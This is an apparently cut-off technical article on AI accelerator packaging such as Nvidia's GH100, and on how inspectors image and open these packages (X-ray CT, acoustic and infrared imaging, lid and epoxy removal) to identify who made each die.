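# Opening AI Accelerator Packages: Interposers, Stacked Memory and Chiplets

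## The parts of an AI accelerator package and how they are joined

An AI accelerator, often called a chip, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that train and run neural networks. It is sold as a package, a finished component that holds several dies (separate pieces of silicon carrying circuits), the wiring between them, a supporting board and often a metal lid. Logic dies do the calculations using data supplied by memory dies, and the two kinds often come from different companies. In Nvidia's Tesla P100, for example, TSMC of Taiwan made the processor die and Samsung made the memory beside it, as Biswas, Varshney and colleagues describe in *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*.

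The printing on the outside of such a package names the seller of the whole component, and a forger can change it. An inspector who wants to know who made each die can get better evidence from the layout of its circuits, the marks in its metal layers and the spacing of its connections. Metal, epoxy or another die covers nearly all of this evidence, so how much an inspector can reach depends on what each part is made of and what holds it to its neighbors.

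### From the lid to the solder balls

Our example is Nvidia's GH100, the processor in its H100 and Grace Hopper products. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart for paying clients, removed one from a server. The package was 58.40 × 55.20 mm and 5.48 mm thick, according to the company's *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*. It contained a single logic die surrounded by six 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), all made by the Korean company SK hynix.

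A package with six memory positions may have fewer than six working memory stacks. Nvidia told the hardware site ServeTheHome that five of the six positions on the H100 module it showed in 2022 were active, and that the sixth was there for manufacturing yield or structural support. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* gives the capacity as 80 gigabytes, which fits five stacks of 16 gigabytes each. An inspector who opens a memory position may therefore find silicon that stores no data.

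The top part is the lid, if there is one. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a paper by Hu, Liang and other TSMC engineers, describes two versions that the company offers, one with a lid and one with only a stiffening ring around the edge. The thermal interface material (TIM) sits between the dies and the lid and carries heat up to the lid. It may be a gel, a polymer film or a metal such as indium.

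The backs of the dies lie under the TIM. The dies face down, with their circuits toward the wiring below, so an inspector who lifts the lid first sees blank silicon. Molding compound, an epoxy full of silica particles, surrounds the sides of the dies. Hunt, Bader and colleagues (2021) explain in *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* that manufacturers add it to even out the heights of different dies so that one heat spreader can cover them all, to steady the joints near edges and corners, and to keep out moisture.

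Small solder-tipped joints called microbumps connect each logic die and each memory stack to the interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring beneath all of them. This side-by-side arrangement is called 2.5D assembly, while stacking dies on top of one another is called 3D assembly. Signals leaving the package pass down through the interposer in vertical metal columns called through-silicon vias (TSVs). They then cross larger solder joints, called C4 bumps, into the package substrate, a laminate of resin and copper. Solder balls on the underside of the substrate connect the package to a circuit board.

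Underfill, another filled epoxy, surrounds the solder joints under the dies and under the interposer. It is needed because the materials expand at very different rates when heated. *Full-Scale GPU-Accelerated Transient EM-Thermal-Mechanical Co-Simulation for Early-Stage Design of Advanced Packages* (2026) uses expansion rates of 2.6 parts per million per °C for silicon, 17 for copper and 25 for solder. At these rates, an unconstrained 50 mm length of silicon heated by 200 °C would grow by about 26 µm, and the same length of copper by about 170 µm. Without underfill, the solder joints would absorb much of such a mismatch. Heating a package to open it puts the same strain on thin silicon.

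The layers are thin. In the same simulation, the substrate is 0.5–1.0 mm thick and the interposer is 0.1–0.3 mm thick. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) models TSMC's packaging with a thinner interposer, 50–100 µm, under a 700 µm die.

The joint sizes in the table below are general ranges, not measurements of the GH100. Most of the spacings come from *HexaMesh* (2022), a study of chiplet layouts, and the interposer joint heights come from the model by Yahyaei and colleagues. The ball diameter comes from *Damage Mechanism of Cu6Sn5 Intermetallics Due to Cyclic Polymorphic Transitions*. The figures for joints inside a memory stack describe an experimental stack in *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021). Pitch is the distance between the centers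 of neighboring joints.

| Joint | What it connects | Typical pitch | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid bond (no solder) | Die to die | 10 µm and below | No bump and no gap |
| Microbump in a memory stack | One memory die to the next | About 40 µm | About 20 µm across |
| Microbump on the interposer | Logic die or memory stack to interposer | 30–60 µm | 12–27 µm high |
| C4 bump | Interposer to substrate | 150–200 µm | About 100 µm high |
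| Solder ball | Substrate to circuit board | 500–1,000 µm | Up to about 760 µm across |

### Silicon interposers and silicon bridges

The GH100 uses TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) packaging. TechInsights' *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball Grid Array* identifies the variant as CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is one continuous piece of silicon. This interposer usually has no transistors, only wiring, TSVs and sometimes capacitors formed in deep trenches.

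A lithography scanner exposes at most about 830 mm² at a time, an area engineers call one reticle, so a larger silicon interposer needs several exposures stitched together. Hu and colleagues report that TSMC reached about 2,500 mm² with four masks, and that beyond this size the stitching slows production and each wafer yields fewer interposers. *CoWoS*, TSMC's current product description, gives the limit for CoWoS-S as 3.3 reticles, or roughly 2,700 mm².

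TSMC recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R for larger packages. In CoWoS-L, small silicon bridges with fine wiring sit only where two dies exchange a lot of data, and molding compound fills the space between the bridges. Copper columns carry power and other signals vertically through the molding. The test package of Hu and colleagues had more than ten such bridges in a 43 × 58 mm interposer, under three logic dies and eight memory stacks. CoWoS-R has no bridges and uses layers of polymer and copper.

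TechInsights found that Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L with the GB100 of its Blackwell generation, which was also its first graphics processor with more than one processor die in a package. Each bridge in CoWoS-L is a separate die, so examiners tracing a package's origin have more parts to identify. TSMC offers the same bridge design for use in several products, so a bridge may be good evidence of who did the packaging but weak evidence of which product it came from.

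The interposer's material also affects what happens when epoxy is removed. A silicon interposer can survive a process that removes only polymer. In CoWoS-L, the body of the interposer is polymer, so the same process carried far enough should leave the bridges loose, with no sign of where each one sat. An inspector would want images of their positions first.

### Inside a memory stack

An HBM stack is a small package inside the accelerator package. It has a base die with control logic at the bottom and DRAM dies, which store the data, above it. TSVs run through the stack. Each of the GH100's stacks holds 16 gigabytes in 16-gigabit dies, so it has eight DRAM dies on one base die. Six such stacks contain 54 dies, and the processor and interposer bring the package's total to 56 pieces of silicon.

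Lee, Park and colleagues at SK hynix built and tested a stack of this type, described in *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*. The base die measured 10.8 × 9.8 mm and the DRAM dies 10.5 × 9.5 mm. The stack was 720 µm high, with gaps of 15 µm between dies. The eight gaps take up 120 µm, which leaves about 600 µm for nine dies, and the top one is thicker than those below it. DRAM dies in current stacks are 30–50 µm thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. An and Zhao (2026), in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, put them at roughly one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM. Silicon that thin bends and cracks easily.

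Manufacturers fill the gaps in one of two ways. Lee and colleagues used mass reflow with molded underfill, in which the assembler places all the chips, melts the solder of the whole stack in one heating, and then lets liquid molding compound flow into the gaps. Their compound was 77% filler, with particles no larger than 3 µm so that they could enter a 15 µm space. In the other method, thermocompression bonding with non-conductive film, the assembler laminates a polymer film over the bumps and then presses the die down with heat, which joins the solder and fills the gap with the film in one step.

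At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, SK hynix described a trade-off between the two processes. The film process is more sensitive to bent dies, while the molded process handles thin dies better but has a narrower margin for filling the gaps, according to live notes in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). With either process, the inspector will find cured polymer in a space narrower than a human hair. The type of polymer may help identify the maker. TechInsights recorded the underfill chemistry, bonding materials, TSV density and dicing method when it examined a Micron stack for *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*.

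Newer stacks fit more silicon into nearly the same height. That Micron stack had twelve DRAM dies on its base die. TrendForce (2026) reported that the industry's height limit was 720 µm through HBM3E and rose to 775 µm for HBM4, and that companies have discussed 825–900 µm for later generations. SK hynix's HBM4 part has more than 20,000 TSVs and 16,148 microbumps on the base die.

Memory makers used to sell every customer much the same base die, but with HBM4 large buyers can have custom ones. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* describes base dies that TSMC makes for use under other companies' DRAM. An inspector trying to identify who made such a stack would need separate evidence from the base die and the memory above it.

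### Assembly, and why opening is not its reverse

Assembly starts in at least two places. The memory maker forms the TSVs, thins the wafers, stacks the dies, fills the gaps and tests the finished stacks. Meanwhile, TSMC makes the interposer, including its wiring, as a whole wafer. It then solders logic dies and memory stacks onto the wafer, adds underfill and molding compound, forms the C4 bumps on the other side and cuts the wafer into modules. Each module is mounted on a substrate and given more underfill, then a ring or a lid with its TIM. Yu (2021), in *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D*, classes CoWoS as "chip last" because the interposer is made before the expensive dies are attached.

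An inspector cannot simply warm the package and lift the parts off in the reverse order of assembly, because the epoxy can still hold the dies in place when the solder is molten. Tin-silver solder melts again at about 220 °C, but molding compound and underfill are thermosets, which means that curing links their molecules into one permanent network. This network softens above a certain temperature (152–186 °C for the three molding resins that Lee and colleagues compared) but never becomes liquid.

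A memory stack has to survive further soldering when it is attached to the interposer, when the interposer is attached to the substrate and when the package is attached to a board. In reliability tests by Lee and colleagues, stacks mounted on an interposer and substrate passed six soldering cycles. Heating an underfilled stack to the melting point of solder therefore does not take it apart. The chip industry has tried to develop underfills that do allow disassembly by heat. *Reworkable No-Flow Underfills for Flip Chip Applications* describes an epoxy that breaks down near 240 °C so that a technician can replace a faulty chip, which the standard formulation in that work did not allow.

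Ordinary epoxy eventually breaks down if heated further. *Thermal and Fire Behavior of a Bio-Based Epoxy/Silica Hybrid* reports that cured resins heated in nitrogen began to decompose at about 280 °C and broke down mainly beyond 340 °C, leaving a char that stayed stable up to 600 °C. Those resins were not packaging compounds, so the temperatures are only a guide, but they are well above the melting point of solder. A package hot enough to lose its underfill would therefore be left with char, loose silica and molten joints.

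The smallest solder joints may not melt again. Tin reacts with copper to form intermetallics, compounds that melt at 415 and 640 °C according to *Laser-Assisted Micro-Solder Bumping for Copper and Nickel–Gold Pad Finish*. In a large solder ball these form a thin layer at the interface, but *Damage Mechanism of Cu6Sn5 Intermetallics* states that 20 µm bumps between stacked chips must turn completely into intermetallic at the first soldering so that they do not collapse at the next one. An inspector could not assume that this has happened in a particular HBM stack, because it depends on the stack's bumps and heating history.

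Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The flat copper pads and surrounding silicon dioxide on one die fuse directly to those on the next after an anneal, which SK hynix says is above 200 °C. Reheating the part to that temperature does not undo the bond, and there is no softer layer between the dies to melt or dissolve. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, consider the method necessary once connections are 10 µm apart or closer. Connections in HBM are not yet that close, and HBM4 still uses microbumps. Semiconductor Engineering expects memory makers to adopt hybrid bonding widely with HBM5, around the end of the decade.

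Operators usually remove the epoxy chemically, and the difficulty is selectivity, meaning how much faster a process removes the unwanted material than the material to keep. Acid removes molding compound quickly, but Biswas and colleagues warn that it often corrodes microbumps, bond pads and the substrate as well. Oxygen plasma attacks the polymer but leaves the silica filler as a residue, which the operator has to wash off. Silica can make up 90% of a molding compound by weight, according to *In Situ Monitoring of the Curing of Highly Filled Epoxy Molding Compounds*. The melting points of pure elements in the table are handbook values.

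| Part | Material | Behavior when heated | What attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid | Copper, usually nickel-plated | Melts at 1,085 °C | Milling; nitric acid |
| TIM, metal type | Indium | Melts at 157 °C | Mineral acids |
| TIM, gel or film type | Filled polymer | Does not melt; breaks down | Scraping; solvents for some types |
| Dies, silicon interposer, bridges | Silicon | Melts at 1,414 °C | Grinding; hot alkali; fluorine-based plasma |
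| Molding compound and underfill | Cured epoxy | Softens at roughly 150–190 °C; decomposes from about 280 °C | Fuming nitric or hot sulfuric acid; oxygen plasma |
| Filler in both | Silica | Stays solid at any temperature used in opening | Hydrofluoric acid; fluorine-based plasma; ultrasonic washing carries it off |
| Solder in bumps and balls | Tin-silver | Melts at about 220 °C | Acids, including those used on epoxy |
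| Fully reacted microbumps | Copper-tin intermetallics | Melt at 415 and 640 °C | Strong acids |
| TSVs, pads and wiring | Copper | Melts at 1,085 °C | Nitric acid; ferric chloride |
| Hybrid bond | Copper and silicon dioxide | Does not separate at soldering temperatures | The chemicals that attack the dies' own wiring and insulation |
| Substrate | Resin laminate with copper | Resin chars | The acids and plasma that remove epoxy |

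### Failure analysis and the examination of origin

Most methods for opening packages come from failure analysis, the industrial practice of finding out why a device stopped working. A failure analyst's requirements differ from an inspector's. The analyst usually has an electrical symptom and a suspected location, and has to reach that spot without altering the defect. Hunt and colleagues worked on a package with one large die and four small ones on a silicon interposer. They had to remove the molding without harming the metal on the interposer or the laminate, because they next needed to send current through that metal to trace where it failed. If the defect is in one die, the others are expendable, but they also obstruct access to it. Chuan Zhang of Nvidia writes in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary* that complex packages make it difficult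 to prepare the target die without damaging the other components.

An inspector examining a chip's origin does not need its circuits to work. Biswas and colleagues reject acid because it corrodes the microbumps, which is a serious fault in a sample for failure analysis. That corrosion may matter little to an inspector who wants to see a die's layout and markings, provided the acid stops before it reaches the die's own metal. Some techniques that failure analysts reject could therefore be good enough for examining origin.

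Inspecting every die in a package is harder than examining a single joint, which a failure analyst can do by sawing through a memory stack. The cut face shows the number of dies, the bump spacing and the type of fill, but the cut removes a strip of the layout from every die it crosses. Grinding down from the top to reach the base die destroys all the DRAM above it. An inspector of a GH100 has to obtain identifying features from up to 56 pieces of silicon, 54 of them in stacks where each die covers the next. Some of the evidence, such as the chemistry of the underfill, is in the material that has to be removed first.

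## Imaging a package before it is opened

Removing the lid, the epoxy or a die destroys the evidence of how those parts fitted together. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), a survey of the failure analysis industry, warns that exposing a structure can redistribute stress, smear interfaces or remove evidence. An inspector should therefore image the whole package first. The images show where each die sits, how its joints are laid out and where to cut. They also record existing cracks, which could otherwise be mistaken for damage from the opening.

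### X-ray images and tomography

In a two-dimensional X-ray image, solder and copper look darker than silicon and epoxy because they absorb more X-rays. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, notes that such an image shows the size of a die and the position of any bond wires but shows little of the transistor pattern, because silicon is nearly transparent to X-rays. In an accelerator package, the solder balls, C4 bumps and microbumps also overlap, because the image projects every layer onto one plane.

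X-ray computed tomography (CT) shows a package's layers separately. The operator turns the sample through a full circle and takes hundreds or thousands of shadow images, from which a computer calculates how strongly each small cube, or voxel, of the sample absorbs X-rays. Excillum's *Metrology for hybrid bonds, microbumps and TSVs in advanced packaging* describes a scan of an eight-layer DRAM stack from Nvidia's GV100 processor. The scan showed voids and cracks inside the stack's 20 µm microbumps.

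CT works less well on the interposer. Yahyaei and colleagues scanned a Tesla P100 at 0.7 µm resolution but could not make out the wiring layers under the microbumps. The large, dense C4 bumps also caused beam hardening, an error that occurs because metal absorbs low-energy X-rays first. Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging* adds that memory stacks scatter X-rays, which makes the image noisy, and that materials of similar density are hard to tell apart. Similar densities could be a problem in CoWoS-L, where silicon bridges sit in silica-filled epoxy. An inspector may have to locate the bridges from the copper columns and dense bumps around them.

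### Field of view and resolution

Suppose a 60 mm package fills the width of a detector 3,000 pixels across. Each voxel is then 60 mm ÷ 3,000 = 20 µm wide. A 100 µm C4 bump spans five voxels and is easy to see. A 25 µm microbump spans little more than one, so the scan shows roughly where the microbumps are but not their shape.

Hybrid bonds are much too small for this scan to resolve. In *High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Imaging of Hybrid Bonding*, Dreier, Nilsson and Tanaka (2026) examined AMD's Ryzen 7 5800X3D, a desktop processor with extra memory bonded to its processor die. Its bond pads are 3 µm wide and 9 µm apart, so one 20 µm voxel would cover about five of them.

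Yahyaei and colleagues advise that a feature be two to three times larger than the resolution. By that rule, imaging the microbump requires a resolution of about 8–12 µm, and imaging the hybrid-bond pad requires about 1–1.5 µm. With 1 µm voxels, the same 3,000 pixels cover 3 mm, so the operator would need 400 scans to cover a package 60 mm square.

The package's size also limits how much the operator can magnify it. In most CT systems, magnification is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to sample. Dreier and colleagues put their sample 1 mm from the source and their detector 440 mm from the source, which magnified the sample 440 times, so each detector pixel covered 0.23 µm of it. A whole GH100 package would have to be at least 28 mm from the source to turn without hitting it. With the detector in the same place, the magnification would fall to about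 16 and each pixel would cover about 6 µm.

Analysts often solve this by cutting the sample first, so some of the sharpest images from this method, though it is called non-destructive, come from packages that were already cut. Dreier and Hållstedt (2025), in *Revealing the Invisible*, recommend sawing out a piece a few millimeters wide. The Excillum team used a laser to cut out a cylinder 0.5 mm across for the 2026 scan of hybrid bonds.

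X-ray microscopes partly get around this by combining geometric and optical magnification, so the sample can stay farther from the source (Meshki Zadeh, Brand and Dehghan-Niri, 2025, *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging*). ZEISS, which makes such microscopes, shows images of one 2.5D package at 35, 11 and 0.72 µm per voxel.

The table lists scans by Excillum staff. The last row comes from Dreier and colleagues and the others from Dreier and Hållstedt.

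| Voxel size | Scan time | Sample | What the scan showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 µm | 30 seconds | Piece of a package with an HBM stack | Bump positions, including missing or misaligned bumps |
| 0.6 µm | 75 minutes | Smaller region of that piece | TSVs 5 µm across and voids inside microbumps |
| 0.4 µm | 6.25 hours | HBM stack | Internal structure of TSVs, pads and microbumps |
| 0.3 µm | 6 hours | Ryzen 7 5800X3D | Hybrid bonds, including positions left unconnected |
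| 0.2 µm | 2.9 hours | 0.5 mm cylinder from a Ryzen 7 5800X3D | Size and shape of individual hybrid bonds |

### Time and radiation dose

Woychik and colleagues write that CT becomes "slow and dose limited" as features approach the submicron range. One reason is that finer resolution requires the X-rays to come from a smaller spot, which has to run at lower power. Dreier and Hållstedt give the achievable resolution as about half the spot's width. Greater magnification also means moving the detector farther away, where fewer X-rays reach each pixel.

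The other reason is noise. A voxel half as wide absorbs about half as much, so the difference the detector must register is half as large. Keeping the image equally clear takes four times as many X-rays through the area of sample that each pixel covers. That area is only a quarter as large, so the dose per unit area rises sixteenfold. Real scans follow this rule only roughly. In the first two rows of the table, the scan with voxels about a quarter as wide took 150 times as long.

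Scanning a whole package at the finest settings is impractical. Gelb (2024) reports an eight-hour scan with 0.37 µm voxels that covered a field of 1.08 × 0.85 mm. Covering the area of the GH100 package once would take about 3,500 such fields, or more than three years of continuous scanning.

Too high a dose can also damage HBM and affect its performance, according to Semiconductor Engineering. This matters less if the inspector plans to destroy the package anyway, but any electrical test or reading of stored serial numbers should come before the long scans.

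It is more practical to scan the whole package coarsely and then take fine scans of a few places, such as one corner of each memory stack. *Advancing Semiconductor Packaging with Micro- and Nano-Scale 3D X-Ray* (Gelb, Gul and colleagues, 2026) describes this method on a machine that resolves about 0.35 µm.

### Laminography and warped packages

A flat package is hard to image with CT because the X-rays have to cross its full width of metal and silicon when it turns edge-on to the beam. Laminography tilts the rotation axis so that the beam always passes through the package's thin dimension, as *A square cross-section FOV rotational CL (SC-CL) and its analytical reconstruction method* (2024) explains. This also lets the source sit close to a wide sample. Gelb and colleagues use laminography on intact circuit boards and 300 mm wafers, and find it faster than CT, with a lower dose.

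Laminography blurs the image vertically because the beam never passes along the plane of the package, so the data lack a cone-shaped set of spatial frequencies. *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging with Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* (2026) describes the effects as stretching along the axis and mixing between neighboring layers. Memory stacks are vulnerable to this because their layers are so close together. Its method fills in the missing data with a generative model trained on other images. An inspector using such a model would want to keep the original reconstruction too, since detail supplied by a model is poor evidence of what is in a particular package.

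A steep detector angle reduces the blur. Dreier and colleagues used 70° and, with about eight hours of exposure, got images of hybrid bonds comparable to those from CT. They had cut out the processor and removed the circuit board behind it, which let them place the source 0.75 mm from the sample, though they call the method fully non-destructive. The substrate and solder balls of an intact accelerator are usually thicker than 0.75 mm, so images of a whole package would probably be coarser.

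Warpage can also mix layers within a single slice of the scan. If a package bends by 100 µm from center to edge, a flat slice can pass through microbumps in one place and the die or interposer in another. *Solving the Warpage Challenge* (2026) describes software that flattens the scan. It fits a smooth surface to the bent structure, calculates how far each point must move to flatten that surface, and shifts the whole volume to match. On flip-chip packages with pins, this separated the layers better and made power rails and connections easier to see.

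Flattening cannot add detail that the scan missed, and the work stresses that the original scan's voxels must be small enough. An inspector should also keep the unflattened scan, because a milling machine has to follow the package's real shape.

### Acoustic microscopy

In scanning acoustic microscopy, the operator puts the package in water and moves an ultrasonic transducer over it. Part of each sound pulse reflects wherever two materials meet, and nearly all of it reflects at an air gap. The method can therefore reveal a crack or an unbonded patch that is too thin to show in an X-ray image. Echoes from deeper layers arrive later, so the operator can image one interface by keeping only the echoes that arrive within a short time window.

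Higher frequencies give sharper images but do not reach as deep. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues report a resolution of 10–15 µm at 300 MHz and about 1 µm at 1.12 GHz. The 1.12 GHz lens focused only 80 µm away, so analysts usually have to thin or remove the layers above the target. Even at ordinary frequencies, they sometimes have to remove thick molding compound first.

Memory stacks are hard to image with ultrasound. Sound travels at about 8,400 m/s in silicon, so a pulse takes roughly 10 nanoseconds to cross a 40 µm DRAM die and return. A three-cycle pulse at 300 MHz lasts just as long, so echoes from neighboring dies overlap. The operator may find a gap near the top of the stack but will have trouble telling which layer a deeper gap is in.

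Some lids block the sound used in acoustic imaging. AMD engineers writing in Chip Scale Review (2026) described checking the thermal interface material (TIM) under a vapor-chamber lid, a hollow lid that carries heat away by evaporating a liquid. Acoustic imaging worked through ordinary lids, but in this one the sound reflected off the vapor before it reached the TIM. X-rays passed through the lid, but a two-dimensional image showed every layer of the package at once. The engineers then used laminography to isolate the plane of the TIM and look for voids before cutting cross-sections.

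Acoustic images can also show that somebody has mishandled a package. *Practical Interpretation of Die Crack Origin in Semiconductor Packages* (2026) compared packages dented from above and from below. Dents from above left small, lopsided cracks near the die surface, while dents from below caused broader vertical fractures. The researchers then opened the packages with chemicals and found damage that closely matched the images. These packages were simpler than an AI accelerator's, so the patterns may not carry over.

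### Infrared imaging through silicon

Infrared imaging can show a die's circuit layout without removing any silicon. Silicon goes from opaque to transparent as the wavelength increases from about 1,000 to 1,100 nm. Huang lit the backs of chips with 1,070 nm light and photographed the reflection from the lowest metal layers with a digital camera without its infrared filter.

The sharpest of these images had a scale of about 1.1 µm per pixel, close to the limit for that wavelength. On a chip made with a 55 nm process, Huang could see memory blocks, input and output circuits and areas of logic with different wiring density, but not individual logic gates. Huang expects the method to give the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns even on processes below 10 nm. Adato, Uyar and colleagues had earlier used the way gates respond to different wavelengths to identify gates that were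 too small to resolve (*Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging*, 2016).

The method needs a bare die back. On an accelerator without a lid, removing the heat sink and cleaning off the thermal paste may be enough. On one with a lid, the lid and the TIM have to come off too. The AMD article in Chip Scale Review describes thin films of aluminum, titanium, nickel-vanadium and gold between the die and an indium TIM. The operator would also have to remove these films, because metal reflects infrared light. In a memory stack, the method should show only the top die, because its wiring hides the dies below.

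### Identifying parts from the images

X-ray scans of a GH100 could confirm the number of logic dies and memory positions. Finer scans could count the dies in each stack and measure its height. They could also show whether a memory position holds a real stack or a plain block of silicon, which would have no TSVs or microbumps. A complete stack that Nvidia had switched off would look the same as a working one.

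The joint layout can narrow the type of part. For example, a stack whose microbump count matches SK hynix's HBM4 is not HBM3. The layout is weaker evidence of who made the stack, because memory companies build to a common standard so that their stacks fit the same processors. The arrangement of TSVs inside the stack may differ between companies, but an inspector would need reference scans of each company's parts to use it.

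X-ray scans will not usually reveal the process generation of a logic die. The finest wires on a current die are a few tens of nanometers wide, about a tenth the size of the smallest detail that the best laboratory machines mentioned here can resolve. X-ray ptychography can map transistors, but Huang points out that it needs an X-ray source the size of a building. Infrared images are more useful for identifying a design, because an inspector can compare the arrangement of memory blocks with a picture of a known die.

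Recognizing signs of rework also requires comparison. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues describe checking for counterfeits by comparing X-ray images with a reference sample to find differences in die size, bond wires or internal structure. Unusual voids or misaligned bumps could mean that somebody has replaced a part, but ordinary manufacturing also causes them. One reference sample may not be enough. When Huang opened memory cards sold under the same brand and capacity, their internal construction varied widely, and Huang suspected that some came from unauthorized production runs.

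## Laboratory experiments on removing lids, molding compound and underfill

Once the images are saved, the operator can start to open the package from the top. Removing the lid and the TIM exposes the backs of the dies. Removing the molding compound then exposes their sides and the surface of the interposer between them. The logic die's circuits remain hidden because the die faces down, but the operator now has room to work on the joints underneath it.

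### Lifting the lid

A bead of adhesive usually holds the rim of the lid to the substrate, and the TIM holds the center of the lid to the dies. The operator first cuts the adhesive with a thin blade, keeping the blade clear of the small capacitors that often sit beside the dies. If the TIM is a gel, the lid may then come off with a gentle twist. A metal TIM solders the lid to the silicon, so pulling on the lid can crack a die.

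Indium melts at 156.6 °C, more than 60 °C below tin-silver solder. An operator can therefore warm the package to about 170 °C and lift the lid while the solder bumps are still solid. However, some molding compounds soften below this temperature, and the package may bend.

Other TIMs do not melt so easily. *Development of an Extremely High Thermal Conductivity TIM for Large Electronics Packages* (2020) describes tests of a metal sheet, a graphite sheet and sintered silver on packages about 45–52 mm wide. Silver melts at 962 °C, far hotter than the rest of the package could survive, so the operator would have to cut away a lid attached with sintered silver.

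Milling needs no heat, but the cutter has to follow the bend of the package. The laboratory company EAG (2025) offers lid removal on a five-axis milling machine that corrects for warpage and works to micrometer accuracy. An operator could thin the lid over the dies with such a machine, then peel or etch off the remaining metal.

### Cutting through indium

Lifting the lid destroys some evidence about the thermal interface material (TIM), including its thickness, its cracks and the order of the metal films on either side. To see these, an analyst cuts through the lid, TIM and die together and examines the cut face. AMD engineers compared ways of doing this on lidded processors in the Chip Scale Review article that also covers vapor-chamber lids.

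Indium is difficult to grind and polish because it is very soft. Its hardness is 1.2 on the Mohs scale, which ranks materials from 1 to 10 by scratch resistance, compared with about 6.5 for silicon and 9 for the alumina in polishing fluid. The engineers first filled the space under the lid with epoxy to support the indium. If the lid had no openings, they sawed off its sides to let the epoxy in. They then ground the sample with silicon carbide paper and polished it with alumina. Debris from the grinding stuck in the indium, and copper from the lid smeared across it and hid the cracks.

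To fix this, the engineers rubbed candle wax onto the grinding paper. Wax is softer than indium, so most of the debris sank into the wax rather than the indium. They also left out the alumina polish. Some copper still smeared, but they could follow cracks along the full length of the TIM and match them to bright areas in an acoustic image. These samples had been through 3,000 temperature cycles between 0 and 100 °C.

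For a cleaner face, the engineers used ion milling, in which a beam of argon ions knocks atoms off the surface. The beam can heat a sample to about 377 °C, so they cooled the stage with liquid nitrogen to protect the indium. The milled face was free of debris and smearing, but only about 4 mm long. A square die with an area of one reticle is about 29 mm wide, so the face would span about a seventh of its width. Ion milling also took longer than grinding. The engineers kept it for fine detail, such as the metal films on the back of the die, which are less than a micrometer thick.

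In *Cross Sectional Imaging of Soft Indium Solder Thermal Interface Materials*, Kurish (2026) reports the same trouble with embedded particles at another company, Universal Instruments. Staff there tried several combinations of grinding paper, ultrasonic baths and nitric acid. They also describe using a microtome, which shaves off thin slices with a knife and needs no abrasive, but the sample has to be small enough to fit the holder.

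An inspector who only wants to know what the TIM is made of can lift the lid and scrape a little off. Finding the thickness and order of the films requires a cross-section, which means cutting through a die, so it would be better to do this on a second package of the same type.

### Five ways to remove the epoxy

Jiaqi Tang compared the main methods for removing molding compound while developing a new one at Delft University of Technology, in *MIP Plasma Decapsulation of Copper-wired Semiconductor Devices for Failure Analysis* (2014). Tang worked mostly with small packages that hold one chip connected by copper wires. The table's times for acid and conventional oxygen plasma come from that work and would be longer for an accelerator. The milling time comes from eeNews Europe's *Small-footprint milling machine improves package decapsulation workflows*, and the time for oxygen-only microwave-induced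 plasma (MIP) comes from Xu's *Optimization of a plasma etching machine for failure analysis of semiconductors* (2023).

| Method | How it works | Speed | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid | Hot nitric acid, or nitric mixed with sulfuric, breaks down the epoxy | Several minutes for a small package | Copper, solder and the substrate |
| Conventional plasma | Oxygen attacks the epoxy in a vacuum chamber; added fluorine attacks the silica filler | Hours to days with oxygen alone; faster with fluorine | Ions and electric fields can harm circuits; fluorine attacks silicon and silicon nitride |
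| Laser ablation | Pulses of light vaporize the compound | Fast for bulk removal | The die surface, if the beam reaches it |
| Precision milling | A rotating tool cuts the compound away | 2–3 minutes for a starting cavity | Anything the tool touches |
| Oxygen-only MIP | A beam of oxygen radicals removes epoxy; a water bath removes the filler | Several hours per sample | Other exposed polymers, such as solder mask |

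Acid is the cheapest and quickest of these methods. Cooling the acid reduces damage to copper but slows the process. Tang found that long heating makes molding compound much more resistant to acid, because the epoxy finishes hardening. Sorrells, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizations and Case Studies*, describe heat-altered compound as a leading difficulty in opening silicon carbide power devices. An accelerator runs cooler than those devices, but one that has spent years in a data center could still take longer to open than a new one, so times measured on an unused package may be too short.

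Acid is also hard to confine because it spreads sideways as well as down. In a package with parts at several heights, it can damage the top die before it uncovers the lowest. Failure analysts still use acid, though. The program in ASM International's *Sample Preparation and Device De-processing* (2026) includes a method from Analog Devices that combines acid with aluminum tape to preserve copper.

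Lasers and milling tools are most useful for removing the bulk of the compound before a gentler process removes the rest. The milling machine that eeNews Europe describes controls depth to 5 µm and leaves a straight-walled cavity ready for acid or plasma. Neither tool removes epoxy selectively over silicon the way a chemical does, so the operator has to know where to stop, and the X-ray scans are the best guide. Phoulady, Mahyari and colleagues warn that fast bulk removal can leave a rough surface and redeposit material on it, which makes electron microscope images harder to interpret. They use an ultrafast laser to get close to the target and a focused ion beam (FIB) to remove the remaining material.

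### The microwave-induced plasma cycle

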